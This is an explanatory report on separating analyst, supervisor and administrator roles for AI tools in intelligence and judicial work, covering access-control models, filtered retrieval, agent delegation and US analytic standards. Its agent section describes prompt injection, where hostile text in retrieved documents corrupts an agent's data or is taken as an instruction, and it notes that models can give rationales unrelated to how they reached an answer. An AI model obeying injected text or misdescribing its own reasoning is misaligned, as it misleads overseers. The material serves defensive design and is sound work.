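# Role separation and oversight in AI tools used for intelligence and judicial decisions

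## The tools, the people who use them and the decisions at stake

Intelligence agencies and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to search large stores of records, link people with events, estimate risk, match faces and voices, and summarise or draft text. Based on the output, an agency may put a name on a watchlist, police may make an arrest, and a judge may refuse bail or issue a ruling. The tools make mistakes, and their users can misuse the underlying data, so agencies and courts divide the work. One person uses the tool, another approves the use or reviews the result, and another runs the system. Security engineers call the strict form of this arrangement separation of duties, a rule that no one person may carry out all the steps of a sensitive action.

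### Four kinds of tool

Search and link-analysis tools find records and link them. The user enters a term, such as a phone number, and the software returns the records that contain it, then the records that share a caller, an address or a bank account with those, and so on. The usual faults are false links, as when two people share a name or a phone has changed hands, and missing records that go unnoticed. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, wants AI for this work, though this is still a plan. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster". The Los Angeles County Superior Court has gone further. In March 2026 it announced a year-long pilot of a tool from the start-up Learned Hand, limited for now to certain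 civil motions. One of its judges, Samantha Jessner, asks the tool for the controlling California authorities on a subject, as Wu describes in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*.

Risk-scoring tools use facts about a person to estimate what that person will do. In criminal courts, the facts are typically age, past convictions and missed court dates, and the estimate is the chance of a new arrest or a failure to appear. If the tool is well calibrated, a score of 30% means that about 30 in every 100 people with similar records went on to be rearrested, but the score doesn't show which 30. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on such tools in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions. It distinguishes between how well a score predicts, how it compares with a human prediction, and how it changes what judges decide. The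 distinction matters because an accurate score does no good if judges ignore it, and does harm if they follow it in the wrong cases. The review finds substantial gaps in the evidence on how judges respond to the scores.

Face- and voice-matching tools compare a picture or a recording with a stored collection. The software converts each face into a list of numbers, measures the distance between lists and returns the closest candidates. Searching a larger collection produces more false matches. If the software wrongly accepts one stranger in 100,000, a search against a million faces will produce about ten innocent candidates, and if the person sought is not in the collection, every candidate is wrong. Mail.ru's *Politico*, a Russian-language news item about the CIA, mentions in one sentence a 50-year-old woman in the United States who spent four months in jail because of an error in AI face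 identification. The sentence gives no name, date or police force, so it only illustrates the stakes.

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. They can summarise, translate and draft, but they also produce fluent, unfounded statements called hallucinations. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) states that no human took part. If so, the report had no responsible author in the ordinary sense. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports only that AI generated it, and although it quotes Ellis at greater length, nothing in those quotations supports Semafor's stronger wording. It also reports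 his assurance that the planned tools "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft key judgments and compare drafts against tradecraft standards.

Courts use language models too. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, has a tool build a timeline from the parties' filings before a hearing, a task he told Wu would take his clerks 30 minutes to an hour. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has decided the case. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) covers a speech in which Sir Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court, described a narrower use by English judges. The judge writes the judgment in the normal way, and the tool then suggests edits for an anonymised version, which the judge can accept or reject. People disagree about how far such tools can be trusted. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford University study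 in which the legal research tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies say they have improved the tools significantly since.

### Analyst, supervisor, administrator

The analyst puts questions to the tool and turns its output into an assessment. In a court, the judge or clerk who uses the tool has this role. The supervisor must approve a use of the tool beforehand or review the result before anyone relies on it. The administrator grants access to the tool and controls its settings, data connections, versions and logs.

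Which of these roles a person holds depends on the task, not on their job title. A judge who asks a tool for a timeline is an analyst, and the same judge reading a clerk's AI-assisted draft is a supervisor. In 2025, two federal judges in the supervising role, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued documents containing false quotations and citations to nonexistent cases. The judges attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. Neither the staff nor the judges caught the errors before the documents went out. Attorneys in the cases did, Wu reports, and Neals then banned generative AI from legal research and drafting in his chambers.

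The administrator may never see a case, yet can change every analyst's results at once by connecting a new database or replacing the model. That is one reason for access rules that deny analysts the administrator's powers and administrators the analyst's. The need for reliable logs is another. In GovCIO Media's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*, Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, points out that a model can give different answers to the same question and concludes that a human has to make the final judgment. Because the answers can differ, nobody can reconstruct an analyst's reasoning by asking the question again. A reviewer needs the original output, which is held in a log that the administrator controls.

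### From raw data to a decision

In an invented case, an agency is investigating the smuggling of restricted electronics and has collected call records, freight documents and pictures from port cameras. An administrator loads all of it into a search tool, tags each set with the legal authority under which the agency collected it, and gives the analysts on the case access. One analyst wants to search for the phone number of a known buyer. Her supervisor checks the purpose and approves the search. The tool returns 40 numbers that were in contact with the buyer, one of which belongs to a freight agent. A face search on a port picture ranks the same man as the top candidate. A language model then summarizes the material in a paragraph in which the freight agent meets the buyer at the port on 3 March.

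All of this is output that nobody has yet assessed. The analyst goes back to the originals and finds the eleven calls, each a day or two before a shipment. But the picture is dark and shows half a face, and no record mentions a meeting. The summary had turned a possible match into a meeting. She strikes the meeting out, writes that the agent probably arranged the shipments, gives her confidence as moderate and lists what the conclusion rests on. Her text is the assessment, which her supervisor checks against the sources and releases. In a busier week they might both have missed the error, since people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias.

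Other people make the decisions. A customs official reads the assessment and opens the next container, which holds restricted chips. A prosecutor then charges the agent. A judge, who may have a risk score in the file, decides whether to detain him until trial, and a jury later decides whether he is guilty.

The vendor, the company that built the tool, knows how it works and may want to keep that secret. It can also restrict how customers use the tool. Defense One reports that in early 2026 the AI company Anthropic declined to ease restrictions that kept its tools out of domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the tools, and Anthropic sued.

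An auditor checks afterwards whether the recorded actions followed the rules. Bill Wright of Everpure, a data storage company, told MeriTalk that auditors need to see what data a model was trained on, how the model changed over time and what it did once deployed. His company has a commercial interest in record-keeping, but the freight case supports his point, because an auditor with only the final assessment could not tell that a meeting had appeared in the draft or who removed it.

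Judges can use AI tools themselves and can also rule on what other people's tools produced. The affected person, here the freight agent, has the most at stake and usually the least information. If the container had been empty, he would probably never have learned of the search.

### Assessment, evidence and judgment

The same facts about the freight agent can appear in an intelligence assessment, in evidence at a trial and in a court's judgment. A statement good enough for an assessment may be of no use in court.

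An intelligence assessment helps an official decide under uncertainty and doesn't have to meet a fixed standard of proof. The analyst may conclude that something is probably true, provided she makes clear how likely it is and how confident she is, and she may draw on hearsay, secret informants and intercepted calls. Its readers are officials with security clearance, and the person it concerns ordinarily has no right to see it, so corrections come mostly from inside government, sometimes late. In February 2026 CIA Director John Ratcliffe ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantively revised. The CIA (2026) said they fell short of analytic tradecraft standards and lacked independence from political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them among hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed. The board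 and the director both owe their positions to the president, so there is room to doubt whether the review was itself free of politics, and an outsider can do little to settle the question without the reports.

Evidence has to persuade a court that has no obligation to trust the agency. The party offering a machine's output must show what it is, where it came from and why the method is reliable. In a US criminal trial, the evidence as a whole must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt; in most civil suits, it only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. The other side sees the evidence and can challenge it, though special procedures limit what a defendant learns about classified material. In the freight case, the chips and the call records could well serve as evidence, but the face match is doubtful. The analyst's "moderate confidence" would not help the prosecutor, because the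 jury has to reach its own conclusion from the underlying facts.

A judgment is the court's own act. The judge applies the law to the facts and gives reasons, normally in public, and the losing side can appeal against them. A drafting tool can therefore make it unclear whether the reasons are the judge's own, a difficulty that a piece of evidence does not raise. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), issued for England and Wales on 9 October, allows AI to support judicial decision-making but not to replace it. Scottish Legal News reports in *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI-generated material and stays fully accountable for it.

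ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* reports that South African judge Ingrid Opperman similarly distinguishes software that helps a judge from software that acts as "decision-maker or verifier of last instance". A case decided in January 2025 by another South African judge, E. Bezuidenhout, helps explain why the verifier belongs in the second group. Only two of the nine authorities cited in an application turned out to exist. When the judge entered one of the citations into ChatGPT, the reply wrongly confirmed that the case existed and was relevant.

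Rodriguez respects the separation of roles by deciding first and drafting afterwards, but nobody outside his chambers can see which came first.

### What courts and the public want to know

A court that examines the use of a tool has to ask whether the use was authorised, whether the tool is reliable and whether the affected person can contest the result. Authorisation covers the collection of the data as well as the approval of the search. Reliability covers both the method in general and how it performed in the case at hand. To contest a result, the person needs enough information to show that it is wrong. Because these tests are separate, a court may reject an accurate match that came from an unlawful search, and lawful authorisation does not rule out a match to the wrong person.

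Federal judges have had fewer occasions to apply them than the spread of the tools might suggest. *Visible to the Court* (2026) draws on a search of US federal court opinions up to 25 April 2026, which found 727 with the term "artificial intelligence" in their first ten pages. One author read them all and kept the 559 in which AI was central to the dispute. The oldest relevant cases date from 2006, and the count covers AI disputes generally, not only those over government tools. The search will also have missed opinions that mention only "facial recognition" or "an algorithm". The larger gap, which no search of opinions can fill, is the cases that people never bring because they never learn that a tool picked them out.

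Journalists, legislators and citizens want to know which tools an institution uses across its cases, on whom, and with what errors, but the available answers are patchy. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has published its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) online, with the stated aim of promoting open justice and public confidence. It covers judges, clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. American courts have often left adoption to individual judges, and not all of it is disclosed. The most systematic figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a random-sample survey of federal judges by Jaitley, Linna, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026). More than 60% of those who replied had used AI in their judicial work, and about 22% used it daily or weekly. But LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their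 work* (2026) reports that only 112 of the 502 judges sampled replied. Depending on how many of the other 390 have used AI, the share of users in the whole sample could be anywhere from about 14% to about 91%.

Anyone who searches US government documents for such answers now needs to look for both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Executive agencies must now use "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in reports, websites, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. The full text, which Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not require agencies to alter earlier regulations, contracts or historical documents. For now,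 it defines the new term as whatever US statute already calls artificial intelligence. The term therefore loses its usual technical sense of a system far more capable than people, and an agency may apply it to software that only scores bail risk.

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes in *What's In A Name?* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose standards many agencies follow, has already announced the change in its own communications. Only Congress can alter the statutory definition, but the order gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one. A broader or narrower definition could change which tools existing laws cover. The order does not bind courts, Congress or the states, so an agency may call a tool "super intelligence" in its report while a court calls the same tool "artificial intelligence" in a judgment about its use.

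## How software keeps the roles apart

In the smuggling case, the analyst could search for the buyer's phone number only after her supervisor approved the search, and neither of them could connect a new database. An agency can put such limits in a staff manual and trust people to follow them. It can also build them into the tool, so that the software blocks a forbidden action whoever attempts it. Computer scientists developed most of the methods for doing this between 1975 and 1996, with banks, hospitals and armed forces in mind.

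### Least privilege and the two-key rule

Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gave two reasons for it. A mistake does less damage when the person who makes it has few powers, and after a misuse, investigators have fewer programs to examine. They give the example of an airline whose booking clerks can make and cancel reservations but can't print the passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to the right level of management.

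The default matters too, and Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to refuse access unless somebody has granted it. An analyst will soon complain if an administrator forgets to grant her access she needs, but when access is open by default and he forgets to bar her from a database she shouldn't see, perhaps nobody will ever notice.

Least privilege doesn't stop people from misusing access they need for their jobs. An analyst who needs to run phone searches can also search for her neighbour's number. For powers like that, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended requiring two keys held by different people, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to gain access.

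David Clark and David Wilson developed the idea in 1987, in a comparison of military and commercial security. Military systems mainly controlled who could read which document. Companies worried more about fraud and error, so they needed to control who could change a record and how. Clark and Wilson therefore tied each user to particular programs and data. A clerk could alter an account only through a program certified as sound, and the person who certified it could not run it. Different people had to carry out the different steps of a sensitive transaction.

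An intelligence agency needs both kinds of control, and a system built for secrecy doesn't automatically provide the other. In 1990 Nash and Poland described a separation policy from commercial practice that the mechanisms in the US military's security criteria could not enforce alone. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. It enforced a sensible separation of duties but met neither the military criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules, so a certificate of compliance was evidently a poor guide to whether a system kept duties apart.

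### Users, roles and permissions

Keeping a separate list of rights for every person becomes unmanageable as staff come and go. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) proposed attaching rights to roles instead. An administrator adds a new analyst to the analyst role and removes her when she leaves. She can't pass her rights to a colleague, whereas the owner of an ordinary shared file can give others access to it. The paper, written at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions target analysts and traffic analysts as examples of military roles. It also mentions the ethics of a judge's chambers as a policy that such controls could support.

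Ferraiolo and Kuhn gave three conditions for a user *s* to carry out a transaction *t*. Here AR(*s*) is the user's active role, RA(*s*) the set of roles open to that user, and TA(*r*) the set of transactions open to role *r*:

1. The user has an active role: exec(*s*, *t*) ⇒ AR(*s*) ≠ ∅.
2. The active role is one of the user's own: AR(*s*) ⊆ RA(*s*).
3. The transaction belongs to that role: exec(*s*, *t*) ⇒ *t* ∈ TA(AR(*s*)).

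All three conditions are necessary, and a system can add more. For instance, a trainee supervisor may hold the supervisor role but be allowed to use only some of its transactions.

The software controls access by whole transactions, which is more precise than giving permission to read or write a file. Ferraiolo and Kuhn point out that a bank teller and an accounting supervisor may need the same read and write access to the same files, the teller to enter deposits and the supervisor to correct them. Similarly, an analyst and her supervisor both write to the record of a search request, but she enters the phone number and he enters the approval.

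Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave the idea its usual mathematical form. It has a set of users *U*, a set of roles *R* and a set of permissions *P*, joined by two assignment relations:

- UA ⊆ *U* × *R*, which lists who has which role.
- PA ⊆ *P* × *R*, which lists what each role may do.

A user works in sessions, and each session *s* belongs to one user. The user chooses which of her roles to activate, so roles(*s*) is a subset of the roles that UA gives her. Her permissions in the session are all those that PA attaches to the active roles:

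perms(*s*) = ⋃ { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA }, taken over every *r* in roles(*s*).

Somebody with a powerful role can therefore leave it switched off for routine work.

Vendors and researchers continued to use the term "role-based access control" in different ways. In *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (2001), Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues complained that it had no single authoritative definition and proposed one. According to NIST, the US standards body ANSI/INCITS adopted the proposal in 2004 as INCITS 359.

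Suppose the agency in the smuggling case has a small team with these roles:

| Person | Role | Submit a search | Approve a search | Grant roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Analyst | yes | no | no |
| Novak | Analyst and Supervisor | yes | yes | no |
| Pruitt | Supervisor | no | yes | no |
| Webb | Administrator | no | no | yes |

UA contains five pairs, two of them for Novak, and PA contains three: (submit, Analyst), (approve, Supervisor) and (grant, Administrator). Every entry in the table follows from these eight pairs. The software would still satisfy all the formulas above if it let Novak look up his former wife's phone number and approve the search himself.

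### Three rules against self-approval

Static separation forbids anyone from holding two conflicting roles. For conflicting roles *r*₁ and *r*₂, no user *u* may have both (*u*, *r*₁) and (*u*, *r*₂) in UA. The software applies the rule when Webb assigns roles. Novak would have to give up one of his roles.

Dynamic separation lets Novak keep both roles but not use them together. No session *s* may have both *r*₁ and *r*₂ in roles(*s*).

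The per-item rule requires that approver(*q*) ≠ requester(*q*) for every request *q*. Novak may approve Hall's searches but not his own. The system can't apply this rule from roles alone, because it also needs a record of who submitted each request.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn used "dynamic" for the per-item rule, with the example of a clerk who may authorise any payment except one he initiated. The later standard uses the word for the session rule. An agency that buys software with "dynamic separation of duty" should ask which one it is getting, because the session rule is much easier to evade:

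| What Novak does | Dynamic | Static | Per-item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits and approves his own search in one session | stops | stops | stops |
| Submits it, logs out, logs in as supervisor and approves it | misses | stops | stops |
| Submits it, moves from an analyst's post to a supervisor's, then approves it | misses | misses | stops |
| Trades approvals with another person who holds both roles | misses | stops | misses |
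| Uses two accounts, one for each role | misses | misses | misses |
| Gets a supervisor to approve it as a favour | misses | misses | misses |

Novak may not even need to log out, because in the model of Sandhu and colleagues a user can have several sessions open in different windows, each with different roles. A stricter version of the dynamic rule forbids him to have both roles active at the same time, even in separate sessions, but he can still use one after the other.

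The per-item rule and static separation each prevent some problems that the other allows, so an agency with enough staff might want both. A small team may not have enough people. If Novak gives up the supervisor role and Pruitt goes on leave, nobody can approve anything. Ferraiolo and Kuhn acknowledged that a static rule could cost more than the losses it prevents. Sandhu and colleagues suggested a compromise in which nobody can hold conflicting roles on the same project. Novak could then be an analyst on the smuggling case and a supervisor on another, although he and somebody with the reverse roles could agree to approve each other's work.

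The per-item rule also depends on each approval locking the search term, the databases and the time limit. If Hall can edit a request after Pruitt, the supervisor, has approved it, she can get permission for one number and search for another.

A person with two accounts can get around every rule that separates roles, because the software compares user names. Sandhu and colleagues therefore required that each user name belong to exactly one person. The personnel office has to enforce this as much as the software does.

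Organisations often let a senior role inherit everything the junior role can do, so a supervisor automatically gets the analyst's permissions and the two roles are no longer separate. Sandhu and colleagues propose a private role that no other role inherits. The agency could let supervisors inherit the right to read search results but keep "submit a search" in a private role for analysts.

Webb can't search for anything, but he can give Hall the supervisor role or create a second account for Novak. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem in 1975. They wrote that checking whether a user called O'Hara can read a file also means checking whether he can change the list of people who may read it, and then who controls that list. Sandhu and colleagues therefore kept administrative permissions in separate roles. If nobody can hold both an administrative role and an ordinary one, an administrator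 can manage other people's access without having it himself, but somebody still needs to monitor what he grants.

The basic role model doesn't control the order of events, so the agency needs additional software to make sure that approval comes before the search. Sandhu and colleagues also left duties out of their models because they thought the subject needed more research. Pruitt's role lets her review a request, but nothing in UA or PA obliges her to read it, so she could approve 50 requests in a minute without breaking any of the formulas.

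NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5, lists the corresponding requirements for US federal agencies. Control AC-5, "Separation of Duties", requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating and to define access rights that support the separation. AC-6, "Least Privilege", limits users, and processes acting for them, to the access their assigned tasks need. AC-3(2), an enhancement of a third control, covers actions that two people must authorise. AC-5 lets the organisation choose which duties to separate, so a system can comply with it without separating searching from approving.

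### Access by attribute and by purpose

Roles become clumsy when access depends on several facts at once. Suppose the agency has 40 open cases, three levels of security clearance and two roles, and wants every combination to have its own permissions. It would need 240 roles. Attribute-based access control replaces them with a rule about the person, the record and the circumstances. For example, Hall may open document *d* if

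clearance(Hall) ≥ level(*d*), and case(*d*) ∈ cases(Hall), and today is before the end date of her assignment.

When Hall moves to another case, the agency can update her access by changing one entry, but her rights become harder to review. Sandhu and colleagues thought it should be about as easy to find out what a role may do as who belongs to it. With an attribute rule, a reviewer may have to test the rule against every document to find out everything Hall can open. A wrong attribute also gives wrong access everywhere it is used. If nobody records that Hall has left the case, for example, the software will continue to give her a member's access.

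An agency can make purpose one of the conditions for a search. It tags each data set with the purposes that the law or its own rules allow, and the analyst must state her purpose before searching. The software permits the search if her purpose is among those allowed for that data set. For example, it might allow a search of call records to investigate smuggling but refuse one to vet job applicants.

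Software can check whether a stated purpose is on the list, but not whether it is true. Novak could type "smuggling" next to his former wife's number. But a supervisor can question the stated purpose before the search, and an auditor can compare it with the case file afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder called a rule that people must follow before they get access a "prescript", and valued it because it creates an opportunity for human judgment. The FBI's pre-approval of certain searches of intercepted messages follows the same logic.

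### Shared indexes and filtered retrieval

All these rules assume that a person asks for a particular record and the software decides whether to open it. Many AI search tools work differently. They cut documents into passages in advance, convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and store the lists in an index. When Hall asks a question, the tool converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

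The tool has to read everything it indexes, including reports that Hall isn't allowed to open. If it then searches under its own account, it may answer her question from an informant's report that the agency has restricted to three people. She never opens the file, so its access check never runs. Even a message that the tool has found nine results but can't show them would reveal to her that somebody is reporting on the subject. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized in 1975 that people might learn protected information by examining indexes, without direct access to the data.

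The remedy is to filter at retrieval. Every passage keeps the access labels of the document it came from. Before the model receives any text, the tool compares those labels with the user's access rights. Filtering the finished answer is much weaker. Once a model has combined an open report and a restricted one in one sentence, software can delete the informant's name but can't reliably tell which of the remaining facts came from him.

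The order of filtering and ranking also matters. Suppose the tool first picks the ten closest passages and then removes the ones Hall is not allowed to read. If eight are restricted, she gets two, even though the index may contain dozens more that she is allowed to read. She may wrongly conclude that the agency knows little. A tool that filters first gives her the ten closest passages she is allowed to read.

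Copied labels go out of date. If Hall leaves the case on Monday and the index updates its labels on Friday, she keeps her access for four more days. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access and to update any stored decision when somebody's rights change. Stored answers need the same check, because a tool that saves a reply written for Pruitt and gives it to Hall when she asks the same question bypasses the filter.

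### Agents and borrowed rights

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a series of steps, such as running searches, opening files and sending messages, and carries them out with other software. Organisations often give an agent one account that serves every user, so the account needs all of those users' access rights. Hall can't open personnel files herself, but an agent that also works for the personnel office can open them for her if she asks.

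Norm Hardy described the same problem in 1988 under the name "the confused deputy". His deputy was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. It had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Each check worked as intended, but the compiler was wrong to use its own authority to carry out the user's request.

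The standard defence is to limit the agent to rights that both it and its user hold:

perms(agent acting for *u*) = perms(agent) ∩ perms(*u*).

If the agent has permission to open call records, freight documents and personnel files, and Hall has permission to open call records, freight documents and port pictures, the agent can open only call records and freight documents when it works for her. When one agent passes work to another, access has to be limited to records that Hall and both agents have permission to open, or the second agent may open records that the first could not. Ordinary software checks these permissions without relying on the model's judgment, so the limit also holds when the model mistakes text in a retrieved document for an instruction.

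Limiting an agent to its user's rights won't prevent every mistake. Hall may read call records and send e-mail, so an agent with the same two rights could send the records to the wrong person. Narrower access reduces that risk. For one task, the agent might get read access to a single case for an hour, with no right to send anything until Hall confirms the recipient.

Dynamic separation is more useful against an agent's errors than against Novak himself, who could evade it by logging in again. If he starts the agent in a session with only his analyst role active, and the agent can't open a new session, it can't approve a search even if it misreads its task.

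When AI agents are involved, the per-item rule must be adjusted to trace both requester(*q*) and approver(*q*) back to the people the agents acted for. Sandhu and colleagues noted that a "user" in their model might be an intelligent autonomous agent, but the separation rules work only if each identity corresponds to one person. Without the adjustment, if Novak's agent submits a search and Novak approves it, the software detects no conflict because the two account names differ.

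*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to carry that information between systems. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "log in with" buttons, so that an agent can present credentials for itself and its user, and a statement of what the user has delegated to it. A database could then grant the agent less than its user's full access and record both identities. These credentials establish whose authority the agent has, but not whether the user wanted a particular action.

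Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed that problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by dividing the work inside the agent. One language model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. Another reads the retrieved documents but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each action. A hostile sentence in a document can't rewrite the plan, but it can still corrupt the data the plan uses. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and users who are asked to confirm too many actions may start to approve them without reading.

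### Classifying what a model writes

Filtering at retrieval protects documents that remain separate from the model. But training on a document changes the model itself, so the model may later reproduce parts of the document for a user who was never entitled to see it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets common policy for the US intelligence agencies, addressed this risk in Intelligence Community Directive 505, signed on 17 January 2025.

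ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires each agency's chief AI officer to decide whether a system could reasonably be expected to disclose or reproduce classified material it has been exposed to. If so, its output takes the highest classification and the most restrictive control markings of any data it has been exposed to. If not, staff classify the output as they would comparable material produced without AI.

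Suppose the agency trains a model on 9,999 unclassified shipping notices and one Top Secret report, and the officer decides that the model could reproduce the report. By default, even the model's summary of a public ferry timetable is then Top Secret, and a customs official without the right clearance couldn't read it. But under the directive, staff may mark a particular output differently if established classification guidance warrants it. Hall's impression that the summary is harmless would not be enough.

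The idea predates ICD 505. Saltzer and Schroeder described a system called ADEPT that tracked the classification of all the data used to create a file and automatically gave the file the highest one. ADEPT's label depended on what a program had read while running, whereas the minimum classification under ICD 505 depends on everything the AI has been exposed to, so it can rise with new training but doesn't fall when the user asks about something harmless.

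This makes the officer's decision important. If the officer wrongly judges a model capable of revealing secrets, it will produce needlessly classified text and its users will complain, but if the officer wrongly judges it safe, it may put secret information into documents with ordinary-looking labels, and nobody may notice. ODNI told the chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community to develop guidelines for the decision and help reconcile agencies' differing conclusions. An agency can make the decision easier by keeping classified documents out of training and supplying them only through filtered retrieval, provided the system doesn't retain them for later users.

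An answer may need a higher classification than any of its sources, even if every source is labeled correctly. ODNI requires agencies to consider this possibility, called "classification by compilation". For example, ten unclassified shipping records could together reveal which port the agency is watching, and a retrieval filter that checks one passage at a time would let all ten through.

Besides a classification for sensitivity, a source may carry other conditions, such as a permitted purpose or a deletion date. ODNI requires AI systems to comply with these handling rules and to carry them forward to the output "as appropriate and feasible". It also wants agencies to keep outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable. Because of those qualifications, a summary may lose the conditions attached to its source. If the call records are open only to smuggling investigations and the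 model's summary of them isn't tagged with that limit, the next analyst can search the summary for any purpose.

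## What analysts and their supervisors must do before an assessment is issued

Access rules determine which reports an analyst like Hall can open, but not whether she draws a sound conclusion from them. US intelligence agencies have analytic standards for that. The standards grew out of a failure in 2002, when the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence (McMahon, 2024, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*).

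Two ODNI directives contain the main rules. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203) covers reasoning, and *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) covers citations. The current versions of both date from January 2015, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The director approved the ICD 203 standards again in June 2023, according to the government page *IC Analytic Standards*. Neither directive mentions AI, so a sentence that began as AI output has to meet the same requirements as one Hall wrote herself.

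### From the question to the release

ODNI specifies what a finished assessment must contain in much more detail than how analysts must produce one. The table combines ODNI's rules with sensible practice.

| Step | Who acts | What that person does | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Analyst and supervisor | Agree what the reader needs to know, and by when | The question and the deadline |
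| Search | Analyst | Searches the relevant collections, including for contrary information | Search terms, collections and known gaps |
| AI output | Analyst | Treats each statement as a lead to check | The prompt, the model version and the original output |
| Source check | Analyst | Opens the report behind each claim | The report's identifier, date and page |
| Draft | Analyst | States the judgment, its likelihood, her confidence and the alternatives | Endnotes, source descriptions and assumptions |
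| Review | Supervisor | Tests the main judgments against the sources | Changes requested, with reasons, and who approved the text |
| Release | Supervisor | Checks the classification, the sourcing and any notice about AI | The final version with all its endnotes |

The directives require the endnotes, the source descriptions and the stored final version. They impose no general duty on Hall to keep her prompts or on her supervisor, Pruitt, to explain an approval, so an agency that wants those records must require them itself.

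The wording of a question can presuppose its answer. If Hall asks a language model how a buyer and a freight agent planned their shipments, she has assumed that they did, and the model's answer may well rest on the same assumption. Under ICD 203 she must be aware of her own assumptions and consider contrary information, so she should also ask for evidence against the suspicion.

ICD 203 also requires analysis to draw on all relevant available information and to reach readers in time for them to act on it. These aims conflict when there is too much to read, which is a large part of why AI tools appeal to analysts. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes OSIRIS, a CIA platform whose language models summarise large volumes of open-source material and answer analysts' questions through a chatbot. An analyst cannot tell from a summary of ten reports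 whether the tool missed an eleventh, so Hall needs to know which collections it searched. ODNI also expects analysts to identify critical gaps and work with collectors to fill them.

A search can also return too much. Under ICD 203, personal information belongs in an assessment only if it serves a specific analytic purpose. If the model's profile of the freight agent includes his wife's medical bills, Hall should leave them out.

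### Checking what the model wrote

ICD 203 sets nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgments, and analyse alternatives. They must also address what matters to the reader, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier assessments, make accurate judgments, and use pictures or charts where they help.

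McMahon, a US government analyst who wrote his paper during a Harvard fellowship, worked out what an AI tool would have to do for its user to meet two of the nine standards. To separate information from judgment, the tool must cite the original documents, mark exact quotations and be able to report facts without characterising them. In his example, a surveillance team sees an espionage suspect drive through stop lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and pull over. A model might summarise this as "evasive" driving, but the suspect could have been lost. The tool should give the observations first, then the interpretation, with a source that explains what counter-surveillance looks like. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion.

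McMahon wants the tool's analysis of alternatives to include plausible rival explanations and the reasons each is weaker than the main one. He derived these requirements from the wording of ICD 203 and recommends an experiment to test tools against them. He also wants the tool to describe accurately how it produced its output, a principle he takes from NIST. This is hard to verify because a language model can write a convincing rationale that has little to do with the computation behind its answer. Hall can therefore rely more on a cited report than on the model's account of its own reasoning.

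Under ICD 206, Hall needs a numbered endnote whenever she cites a source directly or a specific judgment depends on one. The endnote should lead to the most original source that presents the information in a usable form, so she can't cite an AI summary of three reports in place of the reports. She must also describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as an informant's motives or how he learned the information. For intelligence reports, she has to take this description from the report itself and explain any substantial change. If the model shortens "an untested informant with second-hand access" to "an informant" and she copies it, she breaks the rule without noticing.

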